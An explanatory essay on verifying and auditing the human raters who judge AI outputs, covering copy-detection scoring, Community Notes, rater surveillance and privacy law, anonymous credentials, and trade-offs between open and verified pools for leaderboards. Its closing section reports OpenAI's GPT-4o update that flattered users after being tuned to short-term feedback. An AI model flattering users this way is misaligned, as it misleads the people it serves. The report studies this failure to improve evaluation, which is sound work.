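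In simulations, the older methods worked well when few raters copied a chatbot but got worse as the share rose towards a fifth. In a tenth of the simulated crowds for AI preference data, even the best older method ranked a genuine rater above a cheat no more than 45 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The equivalent figure for the corrected method was 77 per cent. The corrected method usually beat ordinary peer prediction even when the platform had chatbot answers to only half the items.

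If cheats use a different chatbot that agrees with the platform's on 90 per cent of items, they score 0.18 in this example even after the correction, more than the careful raters. Careful raters also add less when the platform's chatbot is better. If it is right 95 per cent of the time instead of 80, the careful pair's score falls from 0.12 to 0.03, and the platform would need many more items to distinguish them from copiers. Raters with unusual taste may also earn little, because they seldom agree with their peers.

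*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) extends peer prediction to written answers, with AI models as the participants. An answer scores well if it makes another participant's answer easier to predict. A similar rule could apply to raters' written reasons, but it too would need a correction for copying, since a copied answer predicts the original very well.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

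Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, handles correlated votes differently. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers and X's own staff have also been able to submit AI-written notes, so many of the volunteers now rate AI outputs.

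According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), a matrix factorisation model turns the ratings into a status for each note. In outline, it fits this formula to all the ratings at once:

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's broad appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The model infers viewpoints from past ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics. If 50 raters with similar records like a note and those with opposite records dislike it, the raters' viewpoints and the note's slant explain the ratings, so the note gets little credit for broad appeal. It gets more credit if both groups like it, because slant can't explain that result. This is a good defence against like-minded raters, whether or not they have conferred.

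It is less effective against some other failures of independence. A group could patiently build up opposing voting records and then unite behind one note. Raters with opposite politics who consult the same chatbot could also produce apparent agreement across viewpoints. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) recommends verifying that raters are human, and warns that the scoring method may need adjusting so that it doesn't reward the polished style of AI-written notes over the substance of human ones.

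In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that the most productive AI writer on Community Notes produced 41 per cent of proposed notes in June 2026 and 52 per cent of those that X showed to everyone, but its notes received only 22 per cent of the ratings. They built that writer and work on Community Notes, so they have an interest in the results. Community Notes limits how many notes an AI writer can submit based on how raters judged its earlier ones. The rating form shows that a note was written by AI, which could influence raters.

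Requiring broad agreement takes a lot of volunteers' time. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X will show it, and 54 per cent of undecided notes have fewer. Even among human-written notes with ten ratings or a verdict, only 10.4 per cent were rated helpful and 9.0 per cent unhelpful, which leaves about four in five undecided. A volunteer's rating of a note written by the main AI writer had a 29 per cent chance of contributing to a note that X showed, compared with 17 per cent for notes by the best human writers.

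To save raters' time, the AI writer withdraws notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. It predicts failure from how raters judged earlier notes, so it may discard an unusual note before enough people have considered it. The notes that do appear seem reliable on at least one subject, COVID-19 vaccines. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97 per cent of the notes it examined on that subject to be entirely accurate.

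The method would not transfer easily to every kind of AI rating. It needs several people to rate the same item and enough past ratings to estimate each person's viewpoint. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) used 108,169 ratings of 2,946 Community Notes, or about 37 per note, and kept only raters whose viewpoint the system could estimate. On Arena, visitors write their own prompts, so a pair of answers typically gets one vote. A project that gave many raters the same safety questions could use the method more easily. The method would be a poor way to choose between poems, because a poem that half the raters love and the other half dislike would remain undecided.

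## What do raters give up, and could they prove as much while revealing less?

A platform that checks identity, attention and independence can hold a rater's passport, measurements of their face, screenshots and a history of every choice they made. Some of these records help establish one of the six claims behind a rating, but others have little to do with authentication.

### What paid platforms collect

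Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers its Outlier platform, lets the company and its identity-checking contractor, Persona, collect raters' identity documents, selfies and recordings, and measure their faces. They may do this at sign-up and again "at regular intervals".

Some Outlier projects also monitor the rater's screen. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an August 2026 notice under which Scale AI captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. The images can include other tabs and information about third parties. Scale AI can suspend an account or withhold pay based on automated detection, in severe cases after a single capture.

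Invisible Technologies' *Privacy Policy* (2026) for its contractor platform, Meridial, allows even closer monitoring. The company may record the whole screen and use the webcam to measure the rater's face, track their eyes and check that they are present. On some tasks the webcam is mandatory. Eye tracking is better evidence of reading than mouse movements are, but it is more intrusive.

| Record | Scale AI (Outlier) | Invisible (Meridial) |
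|---|---|---|
| Identity and face verification | Up to 2 years after last use | Up to 3 years after last use |
| Screen images | 7 days | 14 days |
| Screen video | Up to 90 days | 14 days |
| Face and eye data from the webcam during work | The screen tool does not collect them | 14 days |

Both companies can keep records longer for an investigation. Invisible may also share screen recordings and webcam data with a client whose contract requires it, and the client then follows its own privacy policy. A rater therefore can't assume every copy is deleted after 14 days.

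How long a company keeps data largely determines how many people a breach can expose. Suppose 10,000 raters join a platform each year, stay for one year and verify their identity once. If the platform keeps the verification data until two years after they leave, it holds data on about 30,000 people at any time, compared with about 380 if it deletes the data 14 days after the check. Persona promises in its *Controller Privacy Policy* to delete face measurements as soon as a check is complete, but the policy applies where Persona decides how to use the data, so it may not cover checks Persona runs for clients.

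### The complaints against Outlier

On 27 October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier. According to The Standard, two were in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. The complaints involve people who rate AI outputs. A typical Outlier task, according to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*, is to compare two chatbot answers, choose the better one and justify the choice.

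The main allegations in The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* are that up to 19 trackers follow workers on the platform, that the data collected include keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and that workers must repeatedly send Persona identity documents and face videos without learning why. Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 but received no answer. According to Social Mag's *IA : cinq plaintes en Europe visent la surveillance des travailleurs d'Outlier*, the French complainant wrote to Outlier in February and Persona in May, and got only an acknowledgement from Persona. EU law normally gives a company one month to reply, or three in complicated cases.

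Much of the technical evidence comes from DiPLab, a research group in Paris, and Reversing.Works, which reverse-engineers the software of gig-work platforms. They interviewed 35 European workers in 12 countries, who shared records of their computers' network traffic. They found that Outlier used FullStory, a program that logs what visitors do on a web page in enough detail to recreate the session as a video. They said FullStory could in theory recognise the same person on other companies' websites, but they could not show that it did. One worker told La Nación that Outlier had sent her to Persona seven or eight times in two years.

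These findings are not independent of the complaints, since Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français* lists both groups among noyb's partners in the case. Ghostery's *outlier.ai* provides separate evidence, listing 39 trackers, including FullStory, Facebook and TikTok, that Ghostery observed over many visits to Outlier's website. That list may include trackers from public pages that advertise the work, so it does not show which trackers run while someone is rating.

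Scale AI called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate", according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. The company said it tells workers about its practices, obtains their consent, and uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud and pay people correctly. It also said contributors switch on the screen-recording tool themselves and that it does not sell their data. No regulator has announced a ruling on any of the complaints.

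The disputed practices differ in how much they could help authenticate a rater. Repeated face checks have a plausible purpose, because people rent out Outlier accounts, which a check at sign-up can't detect. Session recordings can reveal scripts and pasted text, though they are weak evidence that a rater read the outputs. An advertising tracker from TikTok or Facebook doesn't help establish any of the six claims.

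Outlier may also have created some of its own need for monitoring. Thomas Le Bonniec of DiPLab said workers had described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked for 12 of those hours would have 3.6 minutes per task, so even an honest rater would have a reason to skim.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models, is an example of what can happen to such records. According to Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026), a law firm's notice seeking clients, attackers tampered on 27 March 2026 with LiteLLM, free software that many companies use to connect their programs to AI models. Mercor confirmed on 31 March that the attack had affected it.

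Mercor has confirmed much less than others have alleged. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the company described itself as one of thousands of victims and said it had acted quickly to contain the breach. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and posted samples, including internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not confirm that the material was genuine or how much the attackers had taken.

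By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor strongly disputes what it calls speculative claims.

A person can replace a stolen password within minutes and a stolen passport within weeks, but can't replace their face or voice. An interview recording is especially useful to an impostor because it records the person's voice and facial movements. The impostor could use it with an image of the person's identity document to create a deepfake for another company's identity check. Its success would depend on how well that company detects forgeries, but a leak at one rating platform could weaken authentication at all the others. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection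 company Reality Defender, gave a similar warning about the Mercor breach, though his company profits from such concerns.

The breach did hurt Mercor's business. Meta paused its work with the company, and the headline of Dina (2026), *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, attributes the loss of that client to the breach. But by July, Mercor was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion. Investors' confidence in a platform evidently depends on more than how well it protects its workers.

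Raters may not know which companies hold their documents. Uber drivers, a comparable group, upload their licences to Uber. But Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that an intruder reached licence images through a supplier, Fireworks AI, in October 2026.

### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. This includes measurements that software takes from a photograph of a face to confirm a person's identity, but not the ordinary photograph itself. To use this kind of biometric data, a company needs the general legal basis required for any personal data and must also meet one of a short list of exceptions. The list includes explicit consent but not the company's own legitimate interest.

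In its 2025 policy, Scale AI cites its legitimate interest in reducing fraud as the legal basis for verifying identities in Europe. That might cover looking at a passport, but it isn't enough by itself for face measurements. Explicit consent could permit those if workers were free to refuse. La Nación reports that many workers in the DiPLab study got 70 to 100 per cent of their income from Outlier, so refusing could cost them most of it. Their consent would be more convincing if they had a real alternative to the face check, and Scale AI's policy mentions an alternative "under certain circumstances".

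Scale AI's legal basis for screen monitoring is legitimate interest rather than consent, according to Popular AI. Workers can refuse monitoring, but they then lose access to paid sessions on projects that require it. Regulators would have to weigh Scale AI's need for monitoring against workers' rights.

The GDPR also requires data minimisation, which means collecting only what is necessary for a stated purpose. A platform that needs Spanish speakers' opinions has a reason to check a rater's language and perhaps their country, but not their credit record. Clubic reports that Persona may collect credit data. A platform that wants to refuse duplicate accounts must keep something to compare new applicants with, but it could store a scrambled code made from the document number and delete the image. This would catch someone who used the same passport twice, but not someone who later applied with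 a driving licence.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, prohibits digital labour platforms from using automated systems to identify a worker, including a self-employed one, by comparing their biometric data with a database of many people. Platforms may still compare a worker's face with that worker's own earlier picture if the GDPR allows it. They can therefore confirm that the same person has returned, but apparently can't search all their stored faces to find one person behind several accounts, which is one of the strongest defences against Sybil attacks.

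The directive also forbids platforms from using automated monitoring to process personal data from workers' private conversations. This could be a problem for Outlier, whose screen captures can include private messages, according to Volný's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026).

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. The directive binds governments, so in a country that missed the deadline, a rater generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. Courts there must still interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and the GDPR applies regardless.

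In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new exception to the GDPR's biometric rules as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The exception would let a company use biometric data to confirm someone's identity if that person alone controlled the data or the means of checking them. A phone that compares its owner's face with a template stored on the phone would meet this condition, but a central store of face measurements, which Scale AI's policy permits, would not.

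### Proving a qualification without showing a name

An anonymous credential lets someone prove a fact without handing over the document behind it. Suppose a cardiologist wants to grade medical answers:

1. A medical council checks the doctor's identity and licence once.
2. The doctor's phone creates a secret number and sends it to the council in a sealed mathematical form. The council signs the sealed number together with the words "licensed cardiologist" and an expiry date, without learning the number.
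3. A rating platform asks for proof of a current cardiology licence. The phone proves that it holds the council's signature on such a statement, but doesn't send the signature, which would work like a serial number.
4. The phone combines the secret number with the name of the rating task to make a tag. If the doctor tries to rate the same task again, the phone produces the same tag and the platform refuses the second rating.
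5. For a different task, the phone produces a tag that looks unrelated.

The platform learns "qualified" and "not yet counted". The council knows who the doctor is, but not where the doctor uses the credential.

Step 3 relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A method Claus Schnorr devised in the late 1980s shows how this is possible. In the following example, every result is the remainder after division by 23. The phone's secret is 7, and the platform already knows that 2⁷ leaves a remainder of 13.

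1. The phone picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴, or 16.
2. The platform replies with a random challenge between 0 and 10, in this case 3.
3. The phone calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so it subtracts 11 twice and sends 3.
4. The platform checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³. Both leave 8, so it accepts.

Someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare an answer to only one of the 11 possible challenges, and so has a 1 in 11 chance of passing. Real systems use numbers so large that guessing is hopeless.

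The exchange does not reveal the 7, because anyone could have written a convincing record of it without knowing the secret, by choosing the challenge and the answer first and then working backwards to the opening number, 16. The proof works only because the phone had to commit to 16 before it received the challenge. A credential uses the same idea to prove a longer statement, such as that a council has signed the secret number and that the tag comes from that number.

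### How much a platform can link

A personhood credential uses this technology to prove only that the holder is a real person and not a duplicate. In a 2024 paper that helped to popularise the idea, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues set two main conditions. The issuer must give each person at most one credential, and neither the issuer nor the websites that accept it should be able to track a person across sites, even if they pool their records.

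A platform can still choose how much of a rater's activity on its own site to link, because this depends on what the phone combines with the secret number to make the tag.

| Phone makes a new tag for | What the platform can enforce | What the platform can link |
|---|---|---|
| Each comparison | One vote per person on that comparison | Nothing |
| Each month | A monthly limit per person | One month of votes |
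| Each platform | One account per person and lasting bans | All of a person's votes on that platform |

A new tag for each comparison protects privacy best, but it would do little to prevent fraud on a site like Arena, where each comparison typically gets only one vote. An attacker could cast thousands of votes without repeating a tag. The site would need a monthly or permanent tag to limit how often each person votes.

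With a permanent tag and a lifetime limit of 50 interactions, the attack on Arena's top place that needed 4,120 accounts would need credentials from 4,120 people, and an attacker could no longer get the accounts by creating email addresses. Honest voters would have to install a credential but would not have to give Arena their names, so Arena might keep some of the people who would leave if they faced an ordinary identity check.

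### Where these credentials exist

Simple anonymous tokens are already widely used. Since 2022, Apple devices have been able to send participating websites a token that lets the user skip some CAPTCHAs. The token shows that a trusted company has vouched for the device, but not that each device belongs to a different person, so someone with five phones could obtain tokens on all of them.

World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, comes closer to a personhood credential. It scans people's irises to check that they have not signed up before, then uses zero-knowledge proofs to let them show websites that they are unique without revealing who they are. It had verified more than ten million people by 2025. But these proofs protect people when they use the credential, not when they enrol. Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting data there in March 2024, and Bavaria's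 authority ordered it in December 2024 to let people have their iris data deleted.

EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is a phone app that can hold an identity document, a driving licence or a professional qualification, and it is free and voluntary for individuals. A rater could use one to show a rating platform a medical licence without revealing a home address.

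The wallets don't yet offer everything a personhood credential needs. In the main formats the EU chose, the issuer signs a list of scrambled facts and the holder reveals only the relevant ones. But the signature stays the same each time the holder presents the same copy of the credential, so two websites could compare signatures and recognise the same person. Issuers can prevent this by supplying many single-use copies, but an issuer that shared its records with a website could still identify the holder. The wallets also support pseudonyms, but the initial specification allows a person to create more than one for the same site, so a pseudonym doesn't prove that its owner hasn't already voted.

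Zero-knowledge proofs could close some of these gaps without requiring governments to reissue every document. In 2025 Google added such proofs to Google Wallet, so people could prove their age from an existing digital identity document without revealing anything else. A rating platform could ask for proof of a medical licence in the same way, once medical councils issue licences in a suitable digital form.

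### Lent credentials, false issuers and lost track records

If hackers broke into a platform that used anonymous credentials, they would find tags and ratings but no passport or face scans. The issuer would still hold sensitive records, but a rater who worked for six platforms would have shown their documents to one organisation instead of six. This advantage disappears if each platform requires a different issuer.

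The credential would not stop people from lending their identity. Outlier account owners already rent out accounts opened with real documents, and a credential's owner could likewise approve requests for a stranger. Lending might become safer for the owner, because the platform would have no name to report or ban elsewhere. An issuer can lock the credential to one phone and require the owner's face or fingerprint for each use. This stops a stranger from using a stolen phone, but not an owner from approving requests for a fee. People would be more reluctant to hand over a wallet that also gives access to their bank account, though theft or coercion would then do them more harm.

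Douceur's argument that a large system needs a trusted authority still applies. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, and the proofs would make them indistinguishable from real ones. Accepting several issuers makes a platform less dependent on any one, but a person might then get a credential from each and vote several times. An issuer can also refuse people, so someone without identity documents could lose access to every platform that relies on it.

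Raters in small groups may be identifiable even when the mathematics behind a proof works. If a platform asks for proof that a rater is a paediatric cardiologist, works in Slovenia and speaks Hungarian, only a few people may fit. The rater's written explanations of their ratings could narrow the possibilities further. Paid raters also have to give someone their bank and tax details. A separate payroll company could pay them without seeing their ratings, but it and the platform would have to keep their records apart.

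Unlinkable visits also make it harder to tell good raters from bad ones. Suppose a rater judges 200 items a month and 10 of them are gold questions. If the rater's tag changes every month, the platform has only those 10 results before it must start again. For a rater who is right 80 per cent of the time, 10 results give a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. A permanent tag would provide 120 results in a year and reduce the margin to about 7 points. With a new tag for every comparison, the platform could not use the Dawid–Skene method, look for raters who make the same mistakes, or infer raters' viewpoints as Community Notes does.

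Raters could instead hold their own track record. After each batch, the platform would sign an updated score, and on the next visit the rater would prove that the score was above 85 per cent without revealing which ratings had produced it. The platform would have to make each score valid for only one visit, or raters could keep presenting an old, better one. It would also have to stop people from discarding a bad record and starting again, which again requires a permanent limit of one record per person. Even then, the score would reflect only what the platform had thought to measure. If investigators later suspected that forty raters had copied the same chatbot, they could not compare those raters' old answers.

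## When is a small verified pool better than a large open one?

Checking raters costs money, privacy and votes, so a platform has to decide when fewer but cleaner votes are worth having. An open pool, which admits raters with little or no checking, usually supplies more votes and more fraud. A verified pool admits only people who have passed stated checks. It should contain less fraud, but its raters may be less typical of the people whose opinion the platform wants. Total error puts these problems on one scale:

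total error = √(bias² + sampling variance)

Bias is how far off the result would be on average if the platform ran the same vote many times. Sampling variance measures how much those results would scatter by chance. When opinion is fairly evenly split, the square root of this variance is about 50/√n percentage points for n independent raters.

### A worked comparison

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 55 per cent of a product's users prefer output A to output B, and every fraudulent vote is for B. The open pool's honest raters are typical of users, but the verified raters like A slightly more than the average user does.

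| Pool | Raters | Fraud | Selection shift towards A | Average result for A | Total error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 10,000 | 5% | none | 52.3% | 2.8 |
| Open, with less fraud | 10,000 | 1% | none | 54.5% | 0.7 |
| Verified | 1,000 | 0.5% | 2 points | 56.7% | 2.3 |
| Verified, less typical | 1,000 | 0.5% | 4 points | 58.7% | 4.0 |

With 5 per cent fraud, the open pool gives A an average of 0.95 × 55, or 52.25 per cent, which is a bias of 2.75 points. Chance adds an error of 0.5 points, so the total error is √(2.75² + 0.5²), or 2.8 points. The verified pool with a 2-point shift has a bias of 1.7 points and a chance error of 1.6, which is larger because the pool is smaller. Its total error is about 2.3 points, so it is more accurate than the open pool with a tenth as many raters. It would be less accurate if the shift exceeded about 2.6 points or if the pool had fewer than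 about 500 raters. If fraud in the open pool were only 1 per cent, the open pool would be much more accurate.

The ranking also depends on the direction of each error, and a platform seldom knows the direction or size of any of them. The verified raters' preference for A partly offsets the fraud against it. If they leaned 2 points towards B instead, their error would be 2.8 points, about the same as the open pool's. Raters in real open pools are self-selected too. If the honest open raters leaned 2 points towards B, that pool's error would rise to 4.7 points, and even the less typical verified pool would be more accurate.

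All four pools would almost certainly still pick A as the winner. The size of the error matters more in a close contest, where a few per cent of directed votes can change the result. It also matters more when the votes are used to train a reward model, because the model's scores reflect both which answer people prefer and how strongly.

If fraud stayed at 5 per cent, expanding the open pool to a million raters would reduce its error only from 2.80 to 2.75 points, because the number of dishonest raters would grow in proportion. A larger pool does help against an attacker with a fixed number of votes, because 500 dishonest votes are 5 per cent of 10,000 but only 0.5 per cent of 100,000. It does little to reduce selection bias. A verified pool with a 4-point shift would still be off by 3.7 points with 100,000 raters, and Meng's formula implies that adding volunteers of the same kind helps little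 unless the volunteers make up much of the population.

### Leaderboards that choose or verify their raters

Recruiting raters to quotas can limit a selection shift. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard based on 23,404 paid raters from Prolific. The researchers recruited 22 overlapping groups by age, ethnicity and politics in the United States and Britain, then weighted the results to match census data. Each rater chose a topic, sent at least three messages to two unnamed models at once, and compared the models overall and on four specific qualities. An AI monitor warned raters who wrote low-effort messages, and the researchers removed those who received three warnings, fewer than 1.6 per cent of the sample.

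Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of 28 models, with an estimated 95.6 per cent probability of being the best. Below it, the order depended on who was judging. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and in Britain it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. An open pool of mostly young voters could therefore overrate it even if every vote were honest.

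Some of this movement is probably chance. The smallest group made 1,848 comparisons, or about 132 per model, so a raw win rate has a margin of error of about 9 points. The statistical model reduces this noise by using information from other groups, but many lower-ranked models were so close that a tiny change could move them several places. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which sells access to recruited raters, and they did not run an open vote on the same models. Their results show that the mix of raters matters, but not how much error their recruitment removed.

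Verification without quotas can leave a pool badly unbalanced. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that admits only verified users, with one account per person. Contributors are unpaid but get free access to leading models, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Of the users, 88.6 per cent had a college degree and only 7.4 per cent were 55 or older.

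Suppose that 40 per cent of a chatbot's users have degrees, and that support for one model is 8 points higher among graduates than among everyone else. A pool with Scale AI's share of graduates would overstate that model's support by 3.9 points, close to the shift that made the verified pool the worse choice in the earlier example. The company knows its users' education, so it could correct this by weighting. But only about 114 of 1,000 raters would lack a degree, and their votes would need so much weight that the sample would be only as precise as about 300 evenly weighted raters. Total error would still fall from 4.2 points to 2.9, nearly all of it due to chance. Recruiting to quotas avoids most of this loss of precision.

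Scale AI also found that its verified raters responded strongly to presentation. An answer 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) longer than its rival won 67 per cent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 per cent. When the company adjusted the same votes for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. The adjustment may also have removed some real differences in quality, since a longer answer can be better.

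### Designs between open and verified

A platform can also keep its open pool and use checks to make the result more accurate. The following examples, again with invented figures, use the open pool of 10,000 with 5 per cent fraud.

Votes from raters with good records can be given more weight, based on log-odds where questions have right answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* notes that other voting systems, such as those that identify malicious software, commonly score users on their voting history. Suppose the pool contains 5,700 honest regulars, 3,800 honest newcomers and 500 cheats with new accounts. If a new account gets a fifth of a vote, the cheats' influence falls from 5 to 1.5 per cent and total error falls from 2.8 points to 1.0. But the honest newcomers also lose most of their influence. If their support for A is 10 points higher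 than the regulars', total error rises to 3.7 points, worse than with no weighting. A patient attacker could also build up a good record before cheating.

Capping the number of votes that count from each account works best against someone with few accounts. If all 500 dishonest votes came from one account, counting only 20 of them would cut the dishonest share of votes to about 0.2 per cent. The same 500 votes spread evenly across 25 accounts would all count, so the cap needs to be combined with a check that makes extra accounts hard to get. A cap can still keep most honest votes. On SEAL Showdown, 95.3 per cent of votes came from people who cast fewer than 20, so a cap of 20 would discard less than 5 per cent of all votes.

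A platform can estimate how much fraud its open pool contains by thoroughly checking a random sample of raters. Suppose it interviews 1,000 of its 10,000 raters by video and finds that 50 are cheats who voted for B. It can then estimate that about 5 per cent of the whole pool is fraudulent and divide A's 52.25 per cent share of the vote by 0.95, which gives 55 per cent among honest raters. The total error is about 0.6 points, compared with 1.6 if the platform used only the 950 raters it had confirmed as honest, because the corrected figure still uses all 10,000 votes.

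This method depends on people answering the request. If 200 honest raters ignored it and the platform counted them as cheats, the platform would estimate fraud at 25 per cent and A's support at 70 per cent. The method also can't detect people who never joined the pool. To estimate the resulting error, the platform could have a recruited panel like HUMAINE's judge some of the same outputs and compare the results.

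Arena has tried something similar with answers instead of raters. It labelled more than 1.3 million factual claims from about 130,000 text contests, then combined the labels with people's votes, giving factual accuracy a weight of 25 per cent by default. The combined ranking is optional, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*. Adding the labels can correct for voters who reward a confident falsehood, but not for fraud or an unrepresentative group of voters. Arena also reweights contests in its main ranking so that showing some models more often than others doesn't bias the scores, but this doesn't change the mix of voters either.

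A platform can reserve stronger proof for the ratings that matter most. If 300 of 10,000 ratings concern drug doses and a credential check costs $5, checking only the raters who give those 300 costs $1,500 instead of $50,000, and the check drives nobody away from the other 9,700. The platform should choose which ratings need proof before it sees the votes. If it checked only people who voted for a model that won unexpectedly, some of that model's honest supporters would give up, while its opponents would face no check.

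Arena already ranks models separately on difficult questions. Its Expert ranking uses the 5.5 per cent of prompts that require the most specialised reasoning. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which compares the Expert and general rankings in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 on general prompts, against 1465 for Grok 4.1, but led by 1545 to 1440 on expert ones. On the usual Elo scale, that means Opus would win about 49 per cent of decisive general contests and 65 per cent of expert ones. Arena selects the prompts but does not check the voters' qualifications, so a student can paste in a graduate-level question without being able to judge the answers. The difference could therefore come from harder questions, more knowledgeable voters or both.

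### Grading medical answers

When raters judge medical accuracy, the relevant population is people who can recognise a mistake, so excluding everyone else does not bias the sample. Suppose 80 per cent of clinicians but only 55 per cent of the public would choose the safer of two answers. A vote by 10,000 members of the public would differ from the clinicians' figure by about 25 points, while a random sample of 50 clinicians would typically be within 6 points of it.

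*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a voting site for clinicians only. American users sign in through Doximity, a professional network that verifies their licences, or enter the identification number that the US government assigns to healthcare providers. Those numbers are public, so entering a valid one doesn't prove that it belongs to the user. Clinicians elsewhere must supply credentials, which the site doesn't verify.

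A small pool can produce imprecise rankings, as it did on the site. In about eight months, 357 clinicians cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. That averaged about 260 votes per model, roughly a quarter of the minimum that Arena requires. The likely ranges for the top two models in the main results table overlapped heavily (1093 to 1173 and 1074 to 1138). In neurology and psychiatry, the leading model had won 8 of 13 contests, and a fair coin would land heads at least that often 29 per cent of the time.

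Asking verified clinicians which answer they prefer may also fail to show whether an answer is accurate or safe. Clinicians gave a reason for 153 votes, citing depth and detail in about a third and accuracy in only about a fifth. They also tended to favour answers with more bold text. Wu and colleagues warn that a persuasive but incorrect answer could win. To find out whether an answer is safe, a platform should therefore ask clinicians to look for dangerous errors and omissions instead of asking for a preference.

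### Training a general assistant

A general assistant needs to suit many kinds of people, and most of its raters have no stake in which answer wins. Random errors waste some data but do limited harm, so a strict identity check that excludes older or less educated raters could easily do more harm than the carelessness it prevents. Light checks on a broad pool, with a recruited panel to measure the pool's bias, seem a better use of the money.

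Open feedback also contains information that automatic quality filters may discard. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at real conversations in which a model fixed a problem only when it saw the user's complaint. An AI judge compared the answers revised with and without the complaint, and preferred the fixed one in only 34 per cent of cases for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller. These figures are rough because an AI also judged which answers had fixed the problem, but they suggest that a developer who keeps only the complaints an AI judge finds useful could lose some of the best ones. However, some complaints should not shape a model for everyone. The researchers' filter classified only 48 per cent of complaints as applying to other people asking the same question, since many reflected personal wishes, such as wanting a recipe to be vegan.

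Even carefully recruited raters can't judge qualities that their conversations don't reveal. HUMAINE's raters declared a tie in 65 per cent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10 per cent when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues think ordinary chats seldom gave people a reason to distinguish the models on safety. A developer would probably learn more by giving a few hundred raters difficult safety questions than by verifying thousands more who ask about sport and cooking.

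### Running a public leaderboard

Strict checks are most justified on public leaderboards, where the motive for directed voting is strongest and the top models are often close together. But *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* points to a conflict between realism and control. Open voting resembles ordinary use of AI. Using a known group of raters lets the organisers control qualifications and incentives, but the results may not apply to other people.

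A site could keep its open vote, limit each account's influence and run a recruited panel alongside it. HUMAINE collected about 24,000 comparisons, roughly 1,700 per model, which is enough to estimate a typical model's win rate to within about 2.4 points. Paying raters £9 an hour for that many comparisons, at the median of 15 minutes per task, would cost about £54,000. Arena, which reported an annualised run rate of $100 million in 2026, could afford several such panels a year. A gap between the panel and the open vote wouldn't prove fraud, because the two groups differ in other ways. But if a model's open score suddenly rose while its panel score stayed the same, the site would have good reason to examine the new votes.

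Some distortions of a leaderboard don't come from its voters. Arena lets developers test several unnamed versions of a model before release. If a developer tested ten equally good versions and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average, even if every vote were honest. To address this, Arena marks such a score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes.

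### What users liked about GPT-4o

Total error is useful only if the developer has chosen the right thing to measure. For its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI relied partly on what users liked in the moment, and it released a model that flattered them.

Before the release, most of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on the release specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Two days after completing the release, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage.

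*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer a flattering answer when they first read it, but only 45 per cent would still prefer it a week later. A perfectly representative pool of verified, attentive and independent raters would report 60 per cent, which is 15 points above the figure the developer needs. Asking some of the same people again a week later could reveal the gap.

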